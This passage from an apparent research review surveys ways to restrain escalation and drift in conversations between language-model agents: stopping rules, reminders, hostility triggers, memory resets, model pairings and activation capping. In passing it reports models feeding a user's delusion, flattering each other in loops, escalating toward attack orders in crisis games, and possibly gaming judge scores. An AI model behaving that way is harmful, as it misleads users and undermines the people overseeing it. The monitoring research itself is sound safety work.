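| Full MACI | 77.8% | 0.12 |
| Contentiousness always high | 73.9% | 0.31 |
| Contentiousness always low | 71.8% | 0.26 |
| No threshold for evidence | 72.6% | 0.29 |
| Equal weight for both models | 74.8% | 0.18 |

Keeping contentiousness low throughout gave the least accurate diagnoses. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that groups of only agreeable agents do badly, and is a good reason to lower contentiousness gradually instead of requiring agreement from the first turn.

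The news test comes closer to measuring extremity, but it gives neutral ratings a better score even when the article is slanted. It also measures only the final ratings, so it can't distinguish a change in how fast ratings move during the conversation from a shift in their overall level.

MACI was 3.7 percentage points more accurate at diagnosis than an earlier debate method that kept contentiousness fixed, and it used 19 per cent fewer tokens, though still 2.7 times as many as a single model. Chang and Chang did not test MACI with only the stopping rule removed, so the rule's share of the benefit is unknown.

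In a separate check, increasing the contentiousness setting from 0.1 to 0.9 raised average first-round disagreement from 0.22 to 0.46. None of the tests measured hostility from turn to turn, and the debates averaged fewer than three rounds, which is too short to reveal much about runaway escalation.

### When stopping helps

Other researchers have tested stopping more directly, although they too measured the accuracy of answers, not the intensity of the conversation. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model to decide when a debate should end and what the final answer should be. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, the full system scored 72.0 per cent. With the learned stopping decision but a standard way of choosing the answer, it scored 66.2 or 66.8 per cent, so stopping at a good moment did not produce most of the benefit by itself.

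*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses a stopping rule to save computation. After each round, a judge scores how closely the agents agree, and a statistical test is used to determine whether there is enough evidence to stop. The paper states that the rule does not improve answers by itself.

Stopping when agents agree is also risky, because they can all agree on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) therefore has the system either act on a result or refer it for further review. Its statistical guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance and may not hold if the program uses the results to choose when to stop. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) proposes a rule that does limit the chance of acting on a wrong answer, if similar past debates are a reliable guide to the current one.

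A rule that ends a conversation once the agents agree would affect different kinds of escalation very differently. Two agents that praise each other's plan already agree, so the rule would stop them almost immediately. Two hostile agents with fixed positions might never agree, in which case they would continue until they reached some other limit.

Stopping a conversation also leaves its last message standing. If the conversation has been getting steadily more intense, that message is the most extreme one, and in a crisis game it might be an order to attack. SocraSynth and EVINCE partly avoid this by prompting the models for a conciliatory conclusion.

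### Reminders at fixed times or on demand

The best controlled comparison of schedules and triggers comes from *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), which studied the related problem of models drifting away from a character they have been told to play. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 each played a student with moderate or strong symptoms of ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day.

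After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the students gradually stopped showing the symptoms. The researchers were trying to keep a trait from fading, which is nearly the reverse of damping. The results don't measure escalation, but they are relevant because both problems involve correcting a gradual change.

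Fixed reminders came after turns 8, 16 and 24. Adaptive reminders could come after any check from turn 8 to turn 24, if the score had moved at least 4.3 or 4.4 points from its value at the first check. The reminder was either two general sentences about staying in character or the full description of the character. In a third version, tested only with adaptive timing, another model wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had drifted.

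| Content | Timing | Typical number of reminders | Points lost every four turns | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 2.39 | – |
| General reminder | Fixed | 3 | 1.86 | 22% |
| General reminder | Adaptive | 5 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 3 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Full description | Adaptive | 4 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction | Adaptive | 3 | 0.32 | 87% |

The losses cover the period after turn 8, when the reminders could begin to have an effect. Adaptive timing made no statistically significant difference to the overall rate of drift. It also saved no effort, since the trigger fired at least as often as the schedule. With general reminders, it fired at every opportunity in at least half of the conversations. The characters drifted so quickly that the trigger acted much like a more frequent schedule.

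The content of an intervention mattered more than its timing. A full description worked somewhat better than a general reminder, and a tailored instruction worked much better than either. Leins and colleagues conclude that monitoring is more useful for deciding what to correct than for deciding when to intervene.

That conclusion needs some caution. The model that wrote the tailored instructions saw ratings for the same 18 symptoms the judges used to measure success, so it may have taught the student to score well without making the character more convincing. The tailored version also combined several changes, including an extra model and details from the recent conversation. An equivalent instruction for escalation, such as "you have called your opponent dishonest twice, so answer the figures instead", is promising but was not tested in this experiment.

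### A trigger that fires too late

A trigger can't respond to a problem until the problem is large enough to detect. Suppose a conversation starts at an intensity of 1 and has a gain of 1.2 per turn. A calming instruction lowers the gain to 0.9 on any turn it applies to. The program checks the intensity every four turns and, if it is above 3, gives the instruction on each of the next four turns.

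After four turns, the intensity is only 2.07, so the program doesn't intervene. The intensity passes 3 on the seventh turn, but the program doesn't detect this until the eighth, when it has reached 4.30. The table compares this trigger with a schedule that gives the instruction every third turn.

| Timing | After 4 turns | After 8 turns | Highest point | After 12 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.07 | 4.30 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
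| Trigger | 2.07 | 4.30 | 4.30 | 2.82 |
| Every third turn | 1.56 | 2.42 | 3.13 | 2.82 |

The trigger and the schedule each use four calming instructions and end at the same intensity, because multiplying the same twelve gains in a different order gives the same result. In this simple model, timing changes only the peak intensity. The peak can still matter most. If an agent would launch a missile at an intensity of 4, only the schedule prevents the launch. Real conversations may also be harder to calm once the transcript is full of insults, which would be another reason to act early.

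A lower threshold or more frequent checks would make the trigger faster, at the cost of more false alarms. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, combines a slow trigger with a fast one. A small model rates how intense and how hostile each incoming message is, and a program adds up the hostility:

new total = old total + gain × hostility − decay

Sharma withholds the real numbers, but in an invented example where sustained criticism adds 0.5 per turn and decay removes 0.2, the total rises to 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 would catch the attack on the third turn, although no single message was severe enough to cross it. A separate rule responds immediately to any extremely hostile message. When either trigger fires, the program instructs the model to answer the evidence without copying the hostility, and lowers the model's temperature.

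Sharma tested this on four recent models with scripted ten-turn attacks and single provocations. Four models also acted as judges, giving 16 combinations of speaker and judge. The judges rated the controlled version calmer in 15 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. But the comparison version had no calming instruction, so the benefit may come from the instruction rather than its timing. Because the attacks were scripted, the test also can't show whether calmer replies would have made the attackers less hostile.

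Only hostile messages add to Sharma's total, so two agents exchanging increasingly enthusiastic messages would not set off the main trigger. A separate check for repetition might catch them once they began to loop.

A program could also act on a forecast. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social media platform on which the moderator predicts the effects of several steps, takes only the next one, and then plans again from what happened. Moderators that used feedback recovered better from sudden surges of harmful content than the alternatives, and used severe penalties more selectively. The simulation involved a large population of users, though, and the next turns of a single heated conversation may be much harder to forecast.

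### Corrections that make a conversation swing

A trigger can also overcorrect. Suppose a developer wants conflict to stay between 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale. Above 6, the program prompts the agents to find common ground, and below 4 it prompts them to challenge each other. If each instruction moves conflict by 5 points, a debate that reaches 7 will keep swinging between 7 and 2. If each instruction moves it by 2 points, the debate goes from 7 to 5 and needs no further intervention.

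Leins and colleagues observed a milder version of this with their fixed schedule. Each reminder stayed in the model's context for only one reply. In the four-turn intervals without a reminder, the symptom score fell by about 5 points on average. In the intervals with one, it fell by 0.55 points after general reminders and rose by 0.82 after full descriptions. Some of that difference comes from the early turns, when drift was fastest and reminders had not yet begun. More frequent reminders made the scores slightly steadier.

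Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents*, built a regulator that responds to too little conflict as well as too much, whereas most restraints in this field aim only to reduce it. A student and a GPT-4 agent with an opposing view prepared arguments for a debate. A separate copy of the model classified the conversation by whether they had left the issue underexplored or had started to exhaust it. Depending on the result, the agent's next instruction was either to defend its disagreement or to look for a way to reconcile the two views.

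Without the regulator, the agent sometimes pushed back harder and harder when a student argued with it, and it could become completely cooperative when a student gave it orders. Tanprasert and colleagues saw this while developing and piloting the system, and did not measure how often it happened. The regulated agent also had a more detailed background and personality, so comparing the two agents doesn't isolate the regulator's effect.

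The 144 students in the main study disagreed about which agent was better. Those who valued control liked that the unregulated agent would stop arguing when asked, while those who wanted an intellectual challenge preferred the regulated one. In a conversation between models, the regulator could guard against empty agreement. But because its only outputs are "too little" and "too much", with no option to leave the conversation alone, it could cause swings if its instructions were too strong.

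Engineers have long dealt with similar problems in machines. A car's cruise control, for example, can respond to the current error in speed, the error built up over time, and how quickly the error is changing. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) applies all three at every turn to reduce a visitor's resistance in a conversation. Responding to accumulated error helps when a conversation is stuck, but can push too far. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports this overshoot when adjusting a model's internal activity, and finds that also responding to the rate of change reduces it.

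A simpler protection is to limit the size of each correction. In a simulation of loneliness in a population, *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) let a program change each policy setting by at most 0.05 at a time. The settings moved steadily, while those chosen freely by a language model went back and forth and produced slightly worse results than a fixed policy. However, *RAudit* (2026), which uses the same kind of controller to improve models' reasoning, acknowledges that language models are too random and complex to fit the engineering theory exactly. For example, the same instruction might move one debate by 2 points and the next by 5.

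### Why one threshold does not fit every model

Even a trigger that is well tuned for one model may fail on another. *Toward Agentic Governance* (Zhang, Chu and Krishnan, 2026) tested how models respond when other users challenge a post in a public forum, and recorded how often each model replied over four turns instead of declining to engage.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
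| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57.8% | 46.2% | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.5% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Over the same number of turns, engagement stayed almost flat for Claude, fell for gpt-oss and rose to nearly 100 per cent for Qwen. A trigger set at 80 per cent would fire on Qwen from the second turn and never fire on the other two. Zhang and colleagues warn that a limit on repeated replies calibrated on Claude would fail on Qwen. These figures don't show which model escalates, because replying more often doesn't mean replying more aggressively.

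The same stopping rule can cut one model's conversations short and give another model's more time to escalate. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), simulated juries stopped deliberating after three votes in a row with no change. Deliberations between copies of GPT-4o averaged 44 to 64 turns, depending on the conditions, while those between copies of Llama 4 Scout averaged 60 to 72 because the jurors kept changing their votes.

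A model update can also make a threshold obsolete. On the same forum task, with no special policy in the prompt, GPT-5.4 declined to engage 12.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 declined 40.5 per cent of the time. Leins and colleagues sensibly set their threshold from the normal variation in conversations without reminders, but they averaged it across four models. To set a threshold for escalation, a developer would do better to run unrestrained conversations with each model separately and repeat them after every update.

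## Changing the memory, the pairing or the model's internal state

Because models drift in different directions when left alone, developers can try to restrain escalation by choosing which models talk to each other. They can also change how much of the conversation each model remembers, or adjust a model's internal calculations while it writes. These changes act on what carries intensity from one turn to the next, without changing the agents' instructions.

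### Where each model's debates end up

Ko and Geiping made the most detailed comparison of self-play and mixed-play. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty. They told one agent that it believed in the proposal and the other that it believed the opposite. The mixed-play debates covered 17 pairings.

To compare the debates, they converted every message into a list of numbers, as Reza did with final statements. They then subtracted the average for the topic, so the result mostly reflected how a model talked, regardless of subject. An agent's endpoint is the position of its last message.

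In self-play, the models' conversations began in roughly the same way and then diverged. Nemotron, an Nvidia model, turned to slogans and repeated them word for word. GPT-4o mini kept praising its partner's dedication while adding less and less new content. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to analyse the conversation itself, and late in a debate about New Year's resolutions it wrote that it needed to interrupt the pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 drifted into symbolic lines such as "Stillness shared". When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates, each model ended up writing much as it had before.

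Ko and Geiping measured how distinct these endings were with a separation score. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and they treat anything above 1 as evidence that a model has a region of its own. But their formula always gives a score above 1. Two models whose endpoints had the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

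In another of their tests, which is easier to interpret, grouping the endpoints by model scored 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, and grouping them by topic scored −0.03. Each model seems to have its own typical ending, but these endings overlap a great deal.

### How strongly one model pulls another

In mixed-play, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its usual ending towards its partner's:

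pull = movement towards the partner's usual endpoint ÷ distance between the two usual endpoints

A pull of 0 means that a model ended no nearer to its partner's usual endpoint than it does in self-play on the same topic, and a pull of 1 means that it moved the whole distance. The average pull was 0.27 for Claude Haiku, 0.36 for Qwen 3.5, 0.44 for GPT-4o mini, 0.52 for Grok 4.1, 0.54 for Gemini Flash, 0.59 for Nemotron and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. The GPT-4.1 nano figure comes from a single pairing, with GPT-4o mini.

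The influence was often unequal. Haiku pulled Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash much further than they pulled it, but its advantage over Qwen was small enough to be due to chance.

This measure probably exaggerates the partner's influence. If a self-play debate ended somewhere unusual by chance, the model's next debate would tend to end closer to its average, and some of that shift would count as movement towards the partner. The error raises scores, so it can't explain why Haiku's was so low.

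Most models kept much of their own style in mixed-play, judging by the distance between the two debaters' endpoints. On average, that distance was 23.6 per cent smaller than in self-play, and some narrowing is inevitable when both messages come from one conversation. The two OpenAI models ended 68 per cent closer together, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart.

Which habits pass from one model to another matters more for damping. A judge model scored every message for flattery, negativity and force, which is how firmly the speaker commits to a claim. Ko and Geiping calculated how much each trait rose between the first and last few turns of a debate, then subtracted the rise when the same model debated a copy of itself (self-play). A negative number in the table means the trait rose less, or fell more, than in self-play.

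| Effect of debating with | Flattery | Force | Negativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | −0.20 | −0.29 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.07 | +0.18 | +0.16 |
| Nemotron | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.11 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 |
| Qwen 3.5 | +0.12 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

These are slope effects, and Haiku's are the best evidence that a partner can dampen a conversation without special instruction. But a partner can reduce one form of intensity while increasing another. Grok, for example, slightly reduced flattery but made its partners more forceful and negative. The paper gives no margins of error, and each model faced a different set of partners, so the smaller effects may not be real.

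Haiku's influence seems to come from its tendency to comment on the conversation. In a debate with Gemini Flash Lite about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini praised the question as a "critical metacognitive insight", and the discussion became more abstract instead of returning to phones.

The debates also provide little evidence about calming a quarrel, because most of them became friendlier without intervention. Between the early and late turns, average agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, while negativity fell from 0.31 to 0.13. A debate about school uniforms between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended in repeated thanks and compliments. Models with the same weakness can evidently reinforce it in each other, even if they come from different companies.

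The opinions that Gemini, GPT and Qwen reported tended to become more neutral whichever side the models had, but Grok reported a strong position throughout.

These results suggest choosing a partner with different habits, since a different name alone may not help. In Project Vend, for example, a supervisor less inclined to celebrate might have interrupted the nightly congratulations that the shopkeeper exchanged with its same-model supervisor, though nobody has tested this.

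Pairing two different models doesn't guarantee that a conversation stays varied, even when each has a very short memory. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, two older models without chat training. Each model read only the other's latest message, which was at most 50 tokens long, yet 35 of 50 conversations became repetitive within 25 rounds. In one, the models ended up listing local places they liked to visit, from the grocery store to the car parts shop. Repetition is not the same as intensity, though, and models without chat training may repeat themselves more readily than current assistants.

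### Which models reach the spiritual ending

Models other than Claude also reach the spiritual ending that Anthropic found in Opus 4. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five dialogues for each of seven models. In each dialogue, copies of the model talked for 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and with no task. A judge model assigned each stretch of conversation to one of six phases, and the last two, spiritual convergence and reduction to symbols, counted as the spiritual ending.

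Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached it in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to conflict with Anthropic's tests, in which models from the 4.5 generation onward never reached the bliss state. The definitions may explain the difference, because a conversation that shrinks to single emoji could count as reduction to symbols, whereas Anthropic treated emoji endings separately. The dialogues were also twice as long as Anthropic's and used a different prompt.

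Haiku avoided the spiritual ending here and resisted its partners in the debates, so it looks like a good candidate for keeping another model out of that state. But these dialogues were all self-play, so they don't test whether it would succeed.

Preventing the spiritual ending might not make a model safer, either. After a dialogue, most models with room to improve gave safe answers to harmful requests more often, and the gain was larger after dialogues that reached the spiritual ending. Lopez-Sola and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because those dialogues came mostly from different models than the rest. A dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash harder to misuse, so the spiritual content may have contributed little to the gain. Grok also became less useful, refusing about six times as many harmless requests after a dialogue.

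### What windows, summaries and resets remove

There are several ways for the controlling program to limit how much of the transcript agents reread:

- A sliding window shows each agent only the last few rounds. It removes old insults but also early facts and agreements. In an escalating conversation, it keeps the most intense messages, because those are the latest.
- Periodic clearing lets the history build up, then deletes all but the last round or so. Agents may then repeat arguments they had already settled.
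- A summary replaces old messages with a short account. It can preserve facts and decisions, but whoever writes it chooses what to leave out and how to describe the dispute.
- A full reset removes everything except the original task. It also removes every concession and every piece of evidence that the agents found along the way.

Shortening the history should make a model imitate itself less, and this imitation is one likely source of gain. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier part of the text as it writes. As a conversation grew, models paid more attention to their own previous replies, while their attention to new input stayed about the same.

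They compared four kinds of memory on eight tasks, such as navigating a maze or shopping on a website. The window covered six rounds. Clearing removed all but the latest round when the history reached 12 rounds. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Full history | Sliding window | Periodic clearing | Clearing plus summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
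| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Full history was the worst choice for every model. Adding a summary gave no further benefit on average and could even do harm. On a difficult web research task, agents answered before running out of steps in 29 per cent of cases when their entire history was cleared, and in 64 per cent when a summary replaced it. The average score of those early answers fell from 56 to 37 with the summary. One possible reason is that a tidy summary makes an uncertain search look finished. Keeping the last six rounds alongside the summary removed the problem.

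The agents in these tasks acted on an environment instead of talking to one another, and the scores measure success rather than intensity. Still, the scores show that losing memory doesn't always make agents perform worse. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports a similar benefit for programming tasks that a user explains piece by piece. Accuracy was 83 per cent with the full history and 92 per cent when a reset hid it. By contrast, the agents checking claims in Ji's experiment became less accurate when they couldn't see the previous round. The results may differ because the programming assistant's history is full of its own premature attempts, whereas Ji's agents lost other agents' arguments.

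### Why asking a model to forget is not enough

A developer might keep the history and tell the agents to disregard the heated part. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested this approach with false claims. A simulated user pressed a model more and more insistently to accept a wrong answer, then tried to undo the effect. The experiment covered 14 combinations of seven open models and two sets of factual questions.

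Shnaidman compared the probability that a model assigned to the wrong answer after the repair with the probability it assigned without pressure. A repair counted as successful if this probability and several related measures returned almost to normal.

| Repair | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| The user withdraws the claim | 2 |
| A stronger instruction to ignore the pressure | 2 |
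| Asking the model to check its answer | 3 |
| Replacing the history with a neutral summary | 11 |
| Replacing the history with a reconstruction of the facts | 12 |
| Deleting the pressure from the history | 14 |

The perfect score for deletion is unsurprising, because deletion leaves the model with almost the same text as in the comparison without pressure. Repairs that only added an instruction nearly always failed, which is the more useful finding.

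Deleting the worst message was not enough either. In the five combinations with the most lasting effects, the wrong answer was 46 percentage points more likely than normal after the user asked the model to ignore the pressure. Removing the most insistent turn reduced the increase to 41 points, and removing the two strongest levels of pressure reduced it to 28. It fell to about zero only when all the pressure was removed. If hostility works the same way, a program that deletes only openly abusive messages would leave much of their influence in the milder messages around them.

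A scripted user applied the pressure, and the history also contained the model's own replies, so the experiment can't separate their effects. As an alternative to forgetting, Shnaidman kept the history but added trusted evidence, and accuracy rose from 37 to 93 per cent. But that evidence came from the answer key, and two agents in a dispute rarely have one.

### Hostility that survives a summary

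Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test of memory and intensity in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. They simulated online discussions that began with a post by a person. The first agent to reply was either hostile or constructive, and all the later agents had the same neutral instructions. They ran each discussion both ways, from 200 starting points, to measure how much hostility the first agent passed on, excluding its own messages from the score.

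The later agents read the transcript in some discussions, and a running summary plus the message they were answering in others. The program scored toxicity from 0 to 1 with Detoxify and treated anything below 0.5 as safe.

Transcripts passed on the most obvious hostility. Summaries removed the insults and scored as safe, but agents that read summaries of the hostile discussions still wrote more toxic messages than agents in the matching neutral discussions. Wang and colleagues call this "memory laundering". For example, an agent might read in a summary that the discussion has become heated and that the participants strongly disagree. The summary contains no abuse, but the agent can still infer that it is joining a hostile argument.

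Some of this effect might not come from the summary, because an agent also saw the message it was answering, which could have been hostile even when the summary was clean.

Rewriting toxic messages before the program summarised them greatly reduced the hidden effect. Cleaning the finished summary could leave the effect in place, because a filter that looks for toxic words finds little once the summariser has removed them. Rewriting the messages first adds work, since the program must check every message and rewrite some of them before it updates the memory.

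The experiment measured how hostility spreads from an agent instructed to be hostile. Neither it nor the other memory experiments tested whether two agents that had escalated would do so again after a reset, so the effect of a reset on later intensity is still unknown.

The gain formula shows why a second climb is likely. Suppose intensity starts at 1 and the gain is 1.1 per turn. Without a reset, intensity reaches about 17 after thirty turns. A complete reset every ten turns would keep it below 2.6, but it would climb again after each reset. If each reset instead leaves a summary that preserves half of the rise, escalation slows but continues, with intensity reaching 2.6, 4.7 and 7.3 at the ends of the three ten-turn stretches.

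Some drift may have a natural limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' departures from their original goal levelled off during a conversation, and that reminders of the goal reduced them. If drift does level off, a reset would help only until the drift returned to its usual level, whereas lowering the gain or the push would lower that level.

A reset must also cover anything the agents have stored elsewhere, because Bu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *GraphWake* that stored memories can carry polarization from one discussion into the next.

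### Limiting movement inside the model

A developer with access to a model's internals can act on the drift directly. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in these numbers that shows when a model stops behaving like an ordinary assistant.

They studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same questions both as itself and in up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the ordinary answers, and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how much its current activations resemble those of its normal assistant character.

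Pushing Llama and Gemma far enough away from the assistant end made them write in a mystical, theatrical style. This style sounds like the spiritual ending of some self-play conversations, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether the two have the same cause.

They then measured drift in conversations of up to 15 exchanges, with another model playing the user. The models stayed near their normal position when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

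Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what it has just read rather than on its previous position. In a conversation between two models, this would make the partner's message the main source of drift.

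To limit the drift, they set a floor:

new position = the higher of the current position and the floor

If the floor is 5, a position of 3 becomes 5 and a position of 7 stays at 7. The researchers call this activation capping, and they applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The best floor was close to the average position of the model's ordinary answers.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on 1,100 prompts that tried to make a model misbehave by giving it a bad character. The capped models did no worse overall on four tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But uncapped models gave harmful answers to 65 to 89 per cent of such prompts, so many attempts still succeeded with capping. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using these same tests, so the results probably look somewhat better than they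 would on new ones.

In one case study, a user became convinced that Qwen was awakening, and the uncapped model eventually called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen gave more measured replies and did not encourage the delusion.

In that replay, the user's messages were fixed, so they could not become calmer in response to calmer replies. The only live conversations between two models were those that measured drift, in which one model played a human and neither was capped. The experiments therefore show that capping can steady one side of a conversation, but not how much less intense the other agent's replies would then be.

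Capping may also miss some kinds of escalation. In the debates that GPT-4o mini and Gemini filled with compliments, the models sound like exaggerated versions of a helpful assistant, so their positions on the axis might never fall below the floor. Capping might do nothing about severe actions ordered in polite language. In a debate or wargame, it might pull agents out of the roles the developer wants them to play. Capping works only on models whose activations the developer can change, which rules out most commercial models reached over the internet.

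Further training is a more permanent way to change how a model responds to its history. Wan and colleagues had a model choose each action twice, once with a long history and once with a short one, and trained it to prefer the short-history choice. With periodic clearing, Qwen's average score rose from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama's rose only from 59.2 to 59.8. Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to hostility by showing Llama 3.1 8B a toxic discussion and training it to prefer the reply from the matching neutral discussion. This targets the gain directly, because the model learns to answer a heated message with a calm one. The training worked best when combined with cleaning the transcript and the memory, since training alone leaves the hostile text for the next agent to read.
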